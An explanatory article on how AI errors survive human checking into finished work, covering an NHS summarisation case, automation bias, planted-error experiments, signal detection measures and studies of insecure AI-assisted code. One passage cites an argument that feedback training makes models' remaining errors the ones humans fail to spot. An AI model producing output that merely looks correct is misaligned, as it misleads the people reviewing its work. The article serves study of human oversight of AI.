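# How AI errors survive into finished human work

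## How a model's mistake reaches finished work

People in many professions now start from something an AI system has written, such as a function suggested to a programmer or a letter drafted for a doctor. Some of that output is wrong. Someone is normally responsible for checking it before anyone relies on it, so the number of mistakes in the finished code or letter depends on the checking as well as on the model. Psychologists studied this kind of checking in pilots using cockpit automation well before language models, and researchers now study it in medicine, programming, law and office writing.

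*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London who got a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. He and a nurse went through his record and found summaries from Annie, a tool that processes incoming documents for doctors' practices and suggests codes and a summary to a member of staff. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary left that out and listed chest pain, shortness of breath, likely angina, type 2 diabetes and several drugs with their doses, all of it false. It also gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City.

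According to Matthew Noble, who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS), a member of staff spotted the mistake and started on a corrected version, but got distracted and saved the original by accident. Noble called it a one-off human error. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable if the system produces completely inaccurate summaries. They can both be right, because the diabetes diagnosis first appeared in Annie's output, which makes it an AI-origin error, and the member of staff then saved it by accident. It would have been a human-origin error if the member of staff had typed a wrong diagnosis into a correct summary.

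A propagated error is a mistake that an AI system made and that is still present, in whole or in part, in the finished work. The diabetes entry became one when the member of staff saved it. It would have been one even if no letter had gone out, because the definition does not require harm, and it counts even though somebody had noticed the mistake. Whether an error has propagated depends on when the work counts as finished. Here that is when the record is saved; for a programmer it might be when the code goes into the shared project. A researcher has to choose that point in advance, or a mistake that a nurse finds months later will look like one that the practice caught in time.

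The definition also requires that the error originate with the model. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* looked at two AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. The researchers simulated consultations with a human interpreter and followed the interpreter's 20 errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other carried 12. These errors propagated in the everyday sense, but they fall outside the definition because the interpreter made them first.

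### From output to finished work

How often a model makes mistakes depends on what one counts. *Between the Commits* (2026) measured errors in long coding sessions with Claude and Codex, the coding assistants of Anthropic and OpenAI. About 6% of the checkable facts in their responses were wrong, as were about 10% of the explanations of how something worked or why it had failed. Because a response usually has several such components, the same mistakes give a higher rate when counted by response. At least one component was inaccurate in 23.0% of Claude's responses and 21.6% of Codex's.

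Measured error rates also depend on how strictly errors are counted. *One note in three* (2026) counted errors in 565 notes from three AI scribes in actual use. A first pass found 5,898 candidate errors, of which a panel of two sceptics with a tiebreaker upheld 618, about one in ten. The earliest version of this method, tried on a handful of notes, would have upheld 37.3%. Anyone comparing error rates from two studies should first check how each study decided what counted as an error.

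Next, the person has to see the output. Someone who asks for a single drafted reply will almost always see it, but someone who hands over a long job and looks only at the end result is much less likely to see everything the model produced. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated such jobs in 52 professional domains, and over long workflows even the most capable models corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content. The errors were sparse but severe, and they compounded without any signal to the user. No people took part in the simulation, so it didn't measure how many of these errors a reviewer would find. It does show how a person can end up reviewing one document that contains errors from many steps they never saw.

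The person then adopts all of the suggestion, part of it, or none of it. Adoption means taking an AI suggestion into the work, verbatim or modified. If the person does not adopt a wrong suggestion, its error does not reach the finished work. Adoption is sometimes rare. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of AI-drafted replies to patients. In the real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used.

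A person can still correct what they have adopted from the model, or leave it as it is. Software can easily count edits, but not every edit is a correction, so a heavily edited clinical note may still contain the wrong dose. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians changed names, doses and details of tests, but they also turned paragraphs into bullet lists, moved a patient's surgical history to another heading and cut repetition.

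### Counting the survivors

These steps multiply:

surviving errors = N × e × a × (1 − c)

N is the number of suggestions, e is the share of them that are wrong, a is the share of wrong suggestions that people adopt, and c is the share of those adopted mistakes that they later correct. A vendor can read a tool's overall acceptance rate off its logs, but that rate covers both right and wrong suggestions, while a covers only the wrong ones.

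In an invented case, a model makes 1,000 suggestions, and 10% of them are wrong. People adopt 60% of the wrong ones and later correct a quarter of those, which leaves 45 mistakes in the finished work. A better model then replaces it and is wrong only 5% of the time over the same number of suggestions. People have come to rely on it, so they adopt 90% of its wrong suggestions and correct none, which again leaves 45 mistakes.

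| | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong suggestions | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong suggestions adopted | 60 | 45 |
| Adopted mistakes later corrected | 15 | 0 |
| Mistakes in the finished work | 45 | 45 |
| Survival rate | 45% | 90% |

The survival rate in the last row, a × (1 − c) in the formula, is the share of AI errors shown to people that remain in the finished work. The catch rate is one minus the survival rate, or the share of those errors that people reject at the outset or correct afterwards. In this example, the catch rate falls from 55% to 10%.

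A better model can still reduce the number of mistakes that survive. If people had kept checking as before, halving the model's error rate would have halved the surviving mistakes too, to 22 or 23. The gain disappears only because the survival rate doubles. That rate cannot exceed 100%, so any model that is wrong less than 4.5% of the time would leave fewer surviving mistakes than the first model here, however carelessly people use it.

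Whether people would check a better model that much less is an empirical question, and there are studies of how a tool's quality affects the effort people put into checking. But the errors may also change. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns AI systems that do safety research, argues that training on human feedback pushes output towards looking correct to human judges, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones humans don't spot. The paper does not measure this effect, and it grants that many errors in current output are relatively easy to catch. If it is right, though, e could fall while the survival rate rises, even among people who check as hard as ever.

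A benchmark, a standard set of test questions for a model, can at best measure e for its own tasks, and it doesn't measure a or c. The formula also leaves out correct suggestions that people rejected, which can matter a good deal. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomized trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The model alone scored 92%. Doctors with access to it scored 76%, against 74% for doctors without it, a difference well within chance. Most of the model's advantage was lost before the final answer. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and this was the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. They do show that a model's accuracy can be very different from the accuracy of the work people do with it.

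Another weakness of the formula is that it uses one average for errors of every kind. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed the scores that an AI judge gave to teaching videos. Some of the scores contained planted errors, which researchers insert deliberately to track what happens to them. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones. They disagreed with 55% of the planted scores that were 4 points off, but only 29% of those that were 2 points off. Small errors get through more easily, so the mistakes left in finished work are not a representative sample of the mistakes the model made.

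### The forms that survival takes

In the simplest case, the finished work copies the model's mistake word for word. Annie's false summary went into the record unchanged. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports a similar case from a warning by Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog. A test result had read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage. The AI scribe dropped "null", and the patient heard that they had the condition. Another scribe replaced a drug with one that had a similar name. Anyone with both the AI's output and the finished text can find such copies by comparing them.

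AI text is harder to trace after someone has edited it. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) gave hospital residents two summaries of each of 100 patients' hospital stays, one by the patient's physicians and one by a tool that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without telling them which was which. The residents had ten minutes with the patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. They changed 31.5% of the characters in the AI summaries, but the meaning changed by only 2.4% according to a software measure. Senior physicians then compared the edited pairs. They found less invented or erroneous content in the physician-written summary in 52 of 200 comparisons, less in the AI summary in 19, and no difference in 129. When they favored the physician-written summary on this measure, the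 difference was usually slight. The edited AI summaries were more complete.

The admissions date from December 2023, and the tool had to work from summaries of summaries, which often scrambled the order of events. The team reports that newer models don't need that workaround and that the drafts now cite the clinical notes. But the Healthwatch cases from 2026 suggest that factual slips still occur in fluent medical text.

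A wrong idea can also survive without any copied words. Suppose an analyst reads an AI summary that wrongly blames a fall in sales on prices, closes the window, and writes a report about pricing from scratch. The report repeats the model's mistake, but text matching would not detect it because the analyst wrote every sentence. This is close to what psychologists call anchoring, in which a starting value or draft influences the final judgement or text, even after revision. Sánchez describes a pattern of reliance in which the AI's output anchors the clinician's judgement and the clinician settles disagreements by deferring to it, though he offers this as a conceptual framework and not as an observed type of doctor.

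Some errors are omissions that nobody notices. One summary in the Healthwatch warning left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. Such a note has no false sentence for a reader to notice. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, points out that the reviewer has to recognise what is absent, which is harder than correcting what is present. The same review cites evidence that human checking still helps a lot overall, having cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

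Researchers have trouble with omissions as well. The panel in *One note in three* upheld 18.5% of the candidate errors in which a scribe had added something, but only 6.1% of the candidate omissions. The paper attributes the difference to how objectively each claim can be checked. Whether a note should have mentioned something is often a matter of opinion, so a count of omissions could be too high or too low.

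Finally, people make errors while correcting. Someone might fix a date but leave the treatment schedule that was based on it. The schedule is a propagated error, since part of the AI's mistake remains. Someone else might replace a wrong drug name with another wrong one. The new name is a human-origin error by the definition, although nobody would have typed it if the AI had given the right one. The formula leaves out this error because it counts the AI's mistake as corrected.

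### Automation bias

Some of these mistakes survive because the reviewer could not have known better. The cases in which the right information was available are more puzzling. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. People with this bias may act on wrong advice or miss problems that the system failed to flag. The idea comes from aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated scenarios in cockpits with automated aids, and described the bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

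The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong directive without checking it against other available information, or despite that information. An omission error happens when a person fails to notice or act on a problem because the aid did not raise it. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, applies both terms to clinicians who use AI advice. An omission error is the person's failure and is different from an omission in the AI's text, though the second often leads to the first. For example, if the scribe leaves the migraine prescription out of the note and the doctor sends the note without noticing, the doctor has committed an omission error.

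*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment that isolates the effect. In a simulated flight task, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an aid that announced the events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

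The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong directives that the instruments plainly contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The group with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. An aid can therefore improve the work as a whole while adding mistakes that would not otherwise be there.

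The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was really 94%, so too much trust doesn't seem to explain their errors. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors of both kinds. In three further studies, students read scenarios that showed the aid's recommendation and the gauge reading side by side, each with its stated reliability, and they showed no general preference for the aid. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had failed to seek out the other evidence, rather than seeing it and dismissing it.

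It is uncertain how well this carries over to a drafted letter or a block of code, because the participants were undergraduates using a joystick and the aid issued short commands. The biggest difference is probably how much time, effort and knowledge it takes to find out whether an AI output is right. In the simulator, students only had to glance at a gauge, and they still followed most of the wrong directives. A doctor checking a drafted reply may have to go through the patient's record, and fixing any errors takes more time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on research that drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than it would take to write the replies themselves.

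## Experiments that plant errors and follow them

The experimenters in Skitka's flight task wrote the incorrect directives themselves, so they could count how many the students followed. In many studies of AI errors, researchers likewise plant errors and then look for them in the work people hand in.

### Building the experiment

Researchers need a task for which they know the right answer. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues asked people to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake with advice from a classifier. The reviews came from a collection of 400 genuine ones and 400 that crowd workers had made up, so the researchers knew which were fake. Written work rarely has a single right answer, but researchers can still judge whether following each suggestion would make the text worse.

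Planted errors have to be clearly wrong but plausible enough that a model might have made them. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested whether students choose more carefully when they must justify their choices in writing. GPT-4.1 produced eight suggestions for each student's research proposal, and four were sound. Of the other four, one cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and one put the hypothesis after a long background passage. Keeping a fictitious reference is a more clear-cut mistake than putting the hypothesis too late, so an average over all four flaws has to be read with some care.

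Correct outputs should match the wrong ones in length and tone, or participants will learn to spot the errors by their style. Ideally, each suggestion also has a correct and an incorrect version, with each participant randomly shown one. Otherwise it is hard to tell whether participants caught an error because of its type or its position. Tao and colleagues gave every student the flawed suggestions in the same four positions, which helped the class discuss them afterwards but makes the effect of each flaw hard to separate from the effect of its position.

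When a document contains several planted errors, finding one might affect the search for the others. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested this on AI systems that reviewed scientific papers, each with four planted errors. The researchers set the severity of each error at random, so they could see whether a system was more likely to miss an error if a blatant one was nearby. They found no significant effect. People may differ, since they get suspicious or tired. Because every paper had four errors, the researchers could not tell whether an error is easier to find when it is the only one.

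Software can log what participants accept, what they change and which sources they open as they work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on wrong AI answers and found that nearly all measured whether people relied on the answer, but few measured whether they doubted or checked it. Someone who leaves a wrong date in a report may never have doubted it, or may have looked it up and misread the source. The finished report is the same in both cases, but a warning label could help only the person who never doubted the date.

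Finally, someone compares the finished work with the list of planted errors. The researchers should decide beforehand how to score an error that a participant has only partly fixed.

### Planted and natural errors

Researchers plant errors mainly so that they know how many there are. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI program that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. Human researchers checked 316 possible mistakes that the program had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). This showed how often a flag was right, but not how many mistakes the program had missed, because nobody had a complete list of the mistakes in the papers. So the researchers inserted 90 mistakes of their own, and the program found 60.0% of those.

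To measure how often human reviewers catch naturally occurring errors, researchers first need experts to find every error in the AI's output. If the experts overlook subtle errors, which participants probably overlook too, the measured catch rate will be too high. Planting errors avoids this problem. It also lets researchers choose the type of error and make sure every participant sees enough of them. A model might invent a drug allergy only once in a thousand notes, which is too rare for most experiments to study without planting.

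Planted errors may differ in kind and frequency from natural errors, the ones a model makes on its own. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and notes that nobody knows how this mix compares with the errors in real papers. Together the systems found 93 of the errors. The seven that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information, so a set with more deletions would have made the same systems look worse. Likewise, planting only wrong doses and dates in medical notes would reveal little about how often doctors notice a missing instruction.

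Some researchers compromise by showing people a model's real mistakes more often than the model makes them. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier that was right 86% of the time, but picked reviews so that it was wrong on half of those participants saw. Other researchers don't control the errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to work through ten medical scenarios and met whatever errors the models made. This is more realistic, but two participants with the same scenario may have met different errors, which makes it harder to compare how well they checked.

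### Why the catch rate is not enough

A person who rejects every suggestion catches every error, so the catch rate needs to be reported with the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct suggestions that people reject. Suppose three reviewers each see 20 wrong suggestions and 20 correct ones.

| | Asha | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
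| Correct suggestions rejected | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 95% | 80% |
| Survival rate | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| False rejection rate | 100% | 60% | 10% |

Asha catches every error, but she gets no more use from the tool than if she had turned it off. Ben also catches more errors than Carla, but he rejects far more correct suggestions. If a real tool made 1,000 suggestions and 10% were wrong, Ben would let 5 errors through and reject 540 correct suggestions, while Carla would let 20 errors through and reject 90 correct suggestions. Ben might be the better reviewer for chemotherapy doses, where one surviving error could kill someone. Carla would surely be the better reviewer for the wording of routine emails.

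Real data can also make people seem to check AI answers more carefully than they do. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people had the right answer and the AI then gave them a wrong one, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. But when people were wrong and the AI was right, they took its answer only 34% of the time. Mostly they stuck with their first answer, right or wrong. Eight of the ten datasets come from studies published between 2019 and 2022, so the percentages may not apply to current systems, but an 80% catch rate today would still not show on its own whether people were checking the AI's answers or just keeping their own.

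### Signal detection

Psychologists have a standard way to separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. In this model, each suggestion seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who rejects it if the suspicion passes some threshold. Wrong suggestions seem more suspicious on average, but some good ones seem more suspicious than some wrong ones, so any threshold lets some errors through or rejects some good suggestions, and usually does both.

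A hit here means rejecting a wrong suggestion, and a false alarm means rejecting a correct one. The hit rate is then the catch rate, and the false-alarm rate is the false rejection rate. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the two usual formulas:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The distance between the two groups of suggestions, as the reviewer perceives them, is d′ (pronounced "d prime"). It is zero for a reviewer who cannot tell them apart. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. It is negative for a reviewer who rejects readily and positive for one who tends to accept. Both formulas assume that suspicion varies equally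 in the two groups.

For Carla, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.12 and c is 0.22. For Ben, z(95%) is 1.64 and z(60%) is 0.25, so d′ is 1.39 and c is −0.95. Carla is better at telling wrong suggestions from correct ones, and Ben catches more wrong ones only because he rejects suggestions so readily. Under the model, if Carla lowered her threshold until she rejected 60% of the correct suggestions, as Ben does, she would catch about 99% of the wrong ones.

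The formulas break down for Asha because z(100%) is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of suggestions. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) did this when measuring whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones. Both of Asha's rates become 20.5/21, and her d′ is 0, as it should be. But the fix works badly when a person sees very few errors. If Asha had seen 2 wrong suggestions and 18 correct ones and rejected them all, her d′ would be about −1, as if she preferred the wrong ones.

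Berger and colleagues define hits the other way round, as following correct advice, and false alarms as following wrong advice. This leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c. Their average hit rate of 34% and false alarm rate of 20% give a d′ of only about 0.4.

Separating the two measures is especially useful when testing a training course. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a session that showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, a mix that could have taught them simply to answer "AI" more often. Afterwards, d′ had risen by 0.36, while c had moved by only −0.12, which could easily be chance, so the analysts seem to have become better at telling the images apart. A course on catching AI mistakes would need the same check if most of its examples contained mistakes.

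### Measures that need a first answer

If someone accepts a correct suggestion, they may have recognised that it was right, or they may have thought so already. Schemmer and colleagues wanted to tell these apart, so participants first judged each review alone, then saw the AI's advice, then gave a final answer. The researchers set aside the cases in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, and calculated two rates from the others:

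- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

In their experiment, with 199 participants after one exclusion, relative AI reliance was 29.6% when people saw only the classifier's verdict and 38.9% when the words that influenced it were also highlighted, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was about 70% in both groups. The highlighting therefore seems to have helped people accept good advice without making them noticeably worse at resisting bad advice.

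Other explanations have had mixed effects. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples were more likely to switch to correct advice than people who saw explanations based on features alone. But they were also less likely to resist wrong advice than people who got no explanation. An overall score could hide these mixed effects. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised an overall score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. Yet people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

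Relative self-reliance is easy to confuse with the catch rate. Suppose an AI gives someone 100 wrong answers. The person had the right answer in 60 of those cases and keeps it in 45, so relative self-reliance is 75%. In the other 40 cases the person had made the same mistake as the AI, and corrects only 4. The person therefore catches 45 plus 4 of the 100 errors, a catch rate of 49%. Schemmer and colleagues leave out those 40 cases. If the person sticks with the shared mistake, it is unclear whether they relied on the AI or on themselves, and if they correct it, it is doubtful that they relied on either. Leaving these cases out is reasonable for studying reliance, but it is a serious gap for predicting what ends up in the finished work, because a mistake that the person and the AI both make is especially likely to survive.

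*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used this approach. Another ten counted any wrong advice in the final answer as over-reliance, whatever the person had first thought, a measure much closer to the survival rate. Two papers can therefore report different amounts of over-reliance from identical behaviour.

Asking participants to answer before they see the AI's answer may also change their behaviour. Twenty of the 22 experiments did this. It makes people think first, a form of cognitive forcing, so they may catch more errors than they would at work, where they often see the AI's version first. A doctor who had to write a complete reply before seeing the AI's draft would have little use for the draft. The first answer gives some idea of whether the person would have made the mistake without the AI, which researchers can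 also estimate with a control arm.

### Choosing a planted error rate

Half of the advice in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment was wrong, as were half of the suggestions in Tao and colleagues'. Few people would keep using a tool that was wrong that often, but researchers choose such rates because they need errors to study. If 200 people each review 20 suggestions, a 50% error rate produces 2,000 chances to catch a mistake, while a 5% rate produces 200.

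People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students sorted pictures of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The miss rate rose as cancerous cells became rarer, and when only 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of those on average, although they knew the proportion and had practised. Taking a majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate further. The students were not checking for AI errors, but a reviewer looking for an occasional wrong sentence is in a similar position. An experiment with many planted errors therefore probably overstates the share of errors people would catch in practice.

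Checking less when errors are rare can also be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model reviewed financial drafts written by another AI. Its instructions said that looking up one line would take 3 minutes and that a missed error would waste 10 hours. Under those instructions, checking every line was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. The reviewer checked more as the stated rate rose, though not exactly as the paper's theory predicted. The result shows nothing directly about people, according to the paper, but the calculation applies to them too. Someone who checks everything in an experiment with 50% errors may reasonably check much less at work.

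Seeing an AI tool make errors can also affect whether people want to use it at all. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which earned them $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. A computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool, so it made sense for participants to bid what the chance was worth to them.

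The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Both drops were statistically significant but small. Bids fell by 6 cents, while the expected reward fell by 20 cents, from $0.45 for a tool that works nine times in ten to $0.25 for one that works half the time. That comparison is rough, because the reward also depended on the prompts that participants wrote, and some participants may have disliked gambling. The difficulty of the diagrams on which the tool failed made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected failures on easy ones to put people off more.

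The experiment measured willingness to pay and did not ask participants to find mistakes. It suggests that a high rate of planted errors makes people somewhat more eager to avoid the tool, so they would adopt fewer of its suggestions, good or bad. Along with the results on rare targets, this is a reason to plant errors at about the real tool's error rate and to get enough errors by using more participants or longer tasks. Skitka's flight task used only six wrong directives among 100 events. If a low rate would require too many participants or too long a task, researchers can give different groups different rates and see whether the catch rate changes.

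### Other differences from real work

Participants in an experiment about AI may well guess that some of the answers are wrong, and an absurd planted error would confirm it. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people normally use AI tools to get something done, not to judge whether each answer is true. Tao and colleagues presented their task as preparation for a class discussion and did not tell students to be critical. Researchers can also ask participants afterwards what they suspected, and separately analyse the first planted error each person encountered.

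The tasks are usually short, and little depends on them. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and seven experiments only simulated the AI. Schemmer and colleagues paid participants an extra 12 cents for each correct decision. Someone who stands to lose 12 cents has less reason to check than a doctor whose patient might be harmed, so laboratory catch rates could be too low. But participants also haven't just approved a hundred good drafts and don't have patients waiting, so the rates could instead be too high. Experiments with professionals, such as those on physicians' messages and mammograms, solve part of this problem, but even in those no real patient depends on the answer.

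The people who score the finished work can also introduce errors. If scorers know which texts came from the group with a new safety feature, they may score those texts more leniently, especially where a mistake has been only partly fixed. Removing the labels and having two people score each text independently would help. Scorers who work from a list of the planted errors know exactly where to look for the AI's mistakes, but have no such help finding mistakes that the participants made themselves. If they miss some of the participants' mistakes, the AI will seem responsible for a larger share of the errors than it was.

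## Insecure code written with AI assistants

Code can do everything its author asked for and still let an attacker in, so a programmer who runs it may see no warning like a crash or a wrong total. Most researchers in this area let people program with a real assistant, rather than planting flaws themselves. They look for security flaws in the code people hand in and compare it with code from a control arm, a randomly assigned group that does the same tasks without the AI. This measures whether people end up with less secure code when they have an assistant. It doesn't give a survival rate, because nobody counts all the flaws that the assistant showed to people.

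### The Stanford experiment

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people six short programming tasks, and later dropped one task because it was too vague. They randomly assigned 33 participants to use an assistant based on Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, and the other 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the web. Two raters judged each answer.

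| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open files in one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

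The remaining answers were partly secure, or the raters could not judge them. In the signing task, for example, most people in both groups wrote partly secure code. The usual mistake among those with the assistant was using a poor source of random numbers from their software library.

The database task tested whether people's code was vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into an input such as a name field and the database runs it. This can happen when a program builds the command by pasting in whatever the user typed, as Codex's code often did. According to the paper's text, 36% of people with the assistant handed in code with this flaw, against 7% of those without it, which would be one person out of 14. The paper's results table instead gives 21% for the second group, or three people. The reported p-value of 0.041 fits the lower figure, but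 if the table is right, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The control group had only 14 people, which makes every result fragile. In the signing task, the 3% with the assistant was one person out of 33, and the 21% without it was three out of 14. Perry and colleagues also pooled the five tasks and adjusted for programming experience, student status and security classes. In that analysis, the odds of a secure answer (the chance of one divided by the chance of any other outcome) were about half as high with the assistant, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. In the same kind of analysis for each task, the assistant had no significant effect after a correction for running several tests. The paper's headline claim, that people with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code, is therefore stronger than its most careful analysis supports.

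On the C task, people with the assistant wrote slightly more secure answers but were more likely to introduce integer overflows, where a number grows too large for the memory that holds it. Codex kept answering in JavaScript or Go instead of C, and nobody copied its output directly, so this task is weak evidence of what happens when people adopt an assistant's code.

On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. Among those who wrote insecure encryption code, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without. Within the assistant group, people with insecure answers trusted the assistant more than people with secure ones. In the file task, the average trust rating was 4.0 for those with insecure answers and 1.5 for those with secure answers.

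Perry and colleagues then compared each answer with the most similar output from the assistant, and found that 87% of the secure answers differed from it substantially. The insecure answers ranged from near copies to heavily changed code. They interpret the 87% figure as a sign that secure answers needed informed editing. That is plausible, but a function written from memory, ignoring the assistant, would also differ from its output.

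### A check that looked right

In the file task, participants had to write a function that opens a file at a given location, but only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". One participant first asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, and got one that worked. The participant then added an instruction not to open files outside the folder, and accepted the assistant's new version, which checked whether the location started with "/safedir" and returned nothing if it didn't.

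If this participant had tried one file inside the folder and one outside, the function would have passed both tests. But two dots in a file path mean "go up one folder", so "/safedir/../secrets.txt" starts with the right characters and still leads out of the folder. A symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another location, also gets round the check, because an attacker who can put one inside the folder can point it at any file on the machine. The safe method is to work out the real location first, following all dots and links, and then compare it with the permitted folder.

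The assistant's code often checked the start of the path but usually didn't work out the path's real location. People who got the task right tended to know about that step already or to find it by searching the web. Perry and colleagues suspect that people with an assistant searched less.

The assistant gave another participant signing code that was insecure and lacked a line it needed to run. The error message exposed only the missing line. The participant added it, wrote some tests, saw them pass and submitted the code, which was still insecure.

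About 85% of the participants were students, and nothing depended on their answers. They used a model that is now several generations old. The newer experiments recruited working developers.

### Working developers and newer assistants

For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired 159 developers through a freelancing site to write part of a small web application in Python. Users had to be able to register, log in, and add or delete links. A third of the developers used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security. They scored each working program from 0 to 5, with one point for each of five common flaws it avoided.

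| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Average score out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |

In cross-site scripting, the site displays a user's text without cleaning it, so a script hidden in the text runs in other visitors' browsers. In cross-site request forgery, another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. Nearly everyone left the site open to request forgery, with or without AI.

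The three scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.077). The paid version's advantage over no AI came closest to significance (p = 0.065 after correction for multiple comparisons). If Gemini had any effect, it probably made the code slightly more secure, mainly through better password storage. Some of that improvement may be due to the developers, since one reported that Gemini's first answers stored passwords as plain text, and the researchers could not see how people prompted it.

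Programming experience made a significant difference. Each additional standard deviation of experience (about five years) raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by 43% according to the paper's text and 23% according to its table. Even the larger figure is modest, and experience explained only a small part of the variation in scores.

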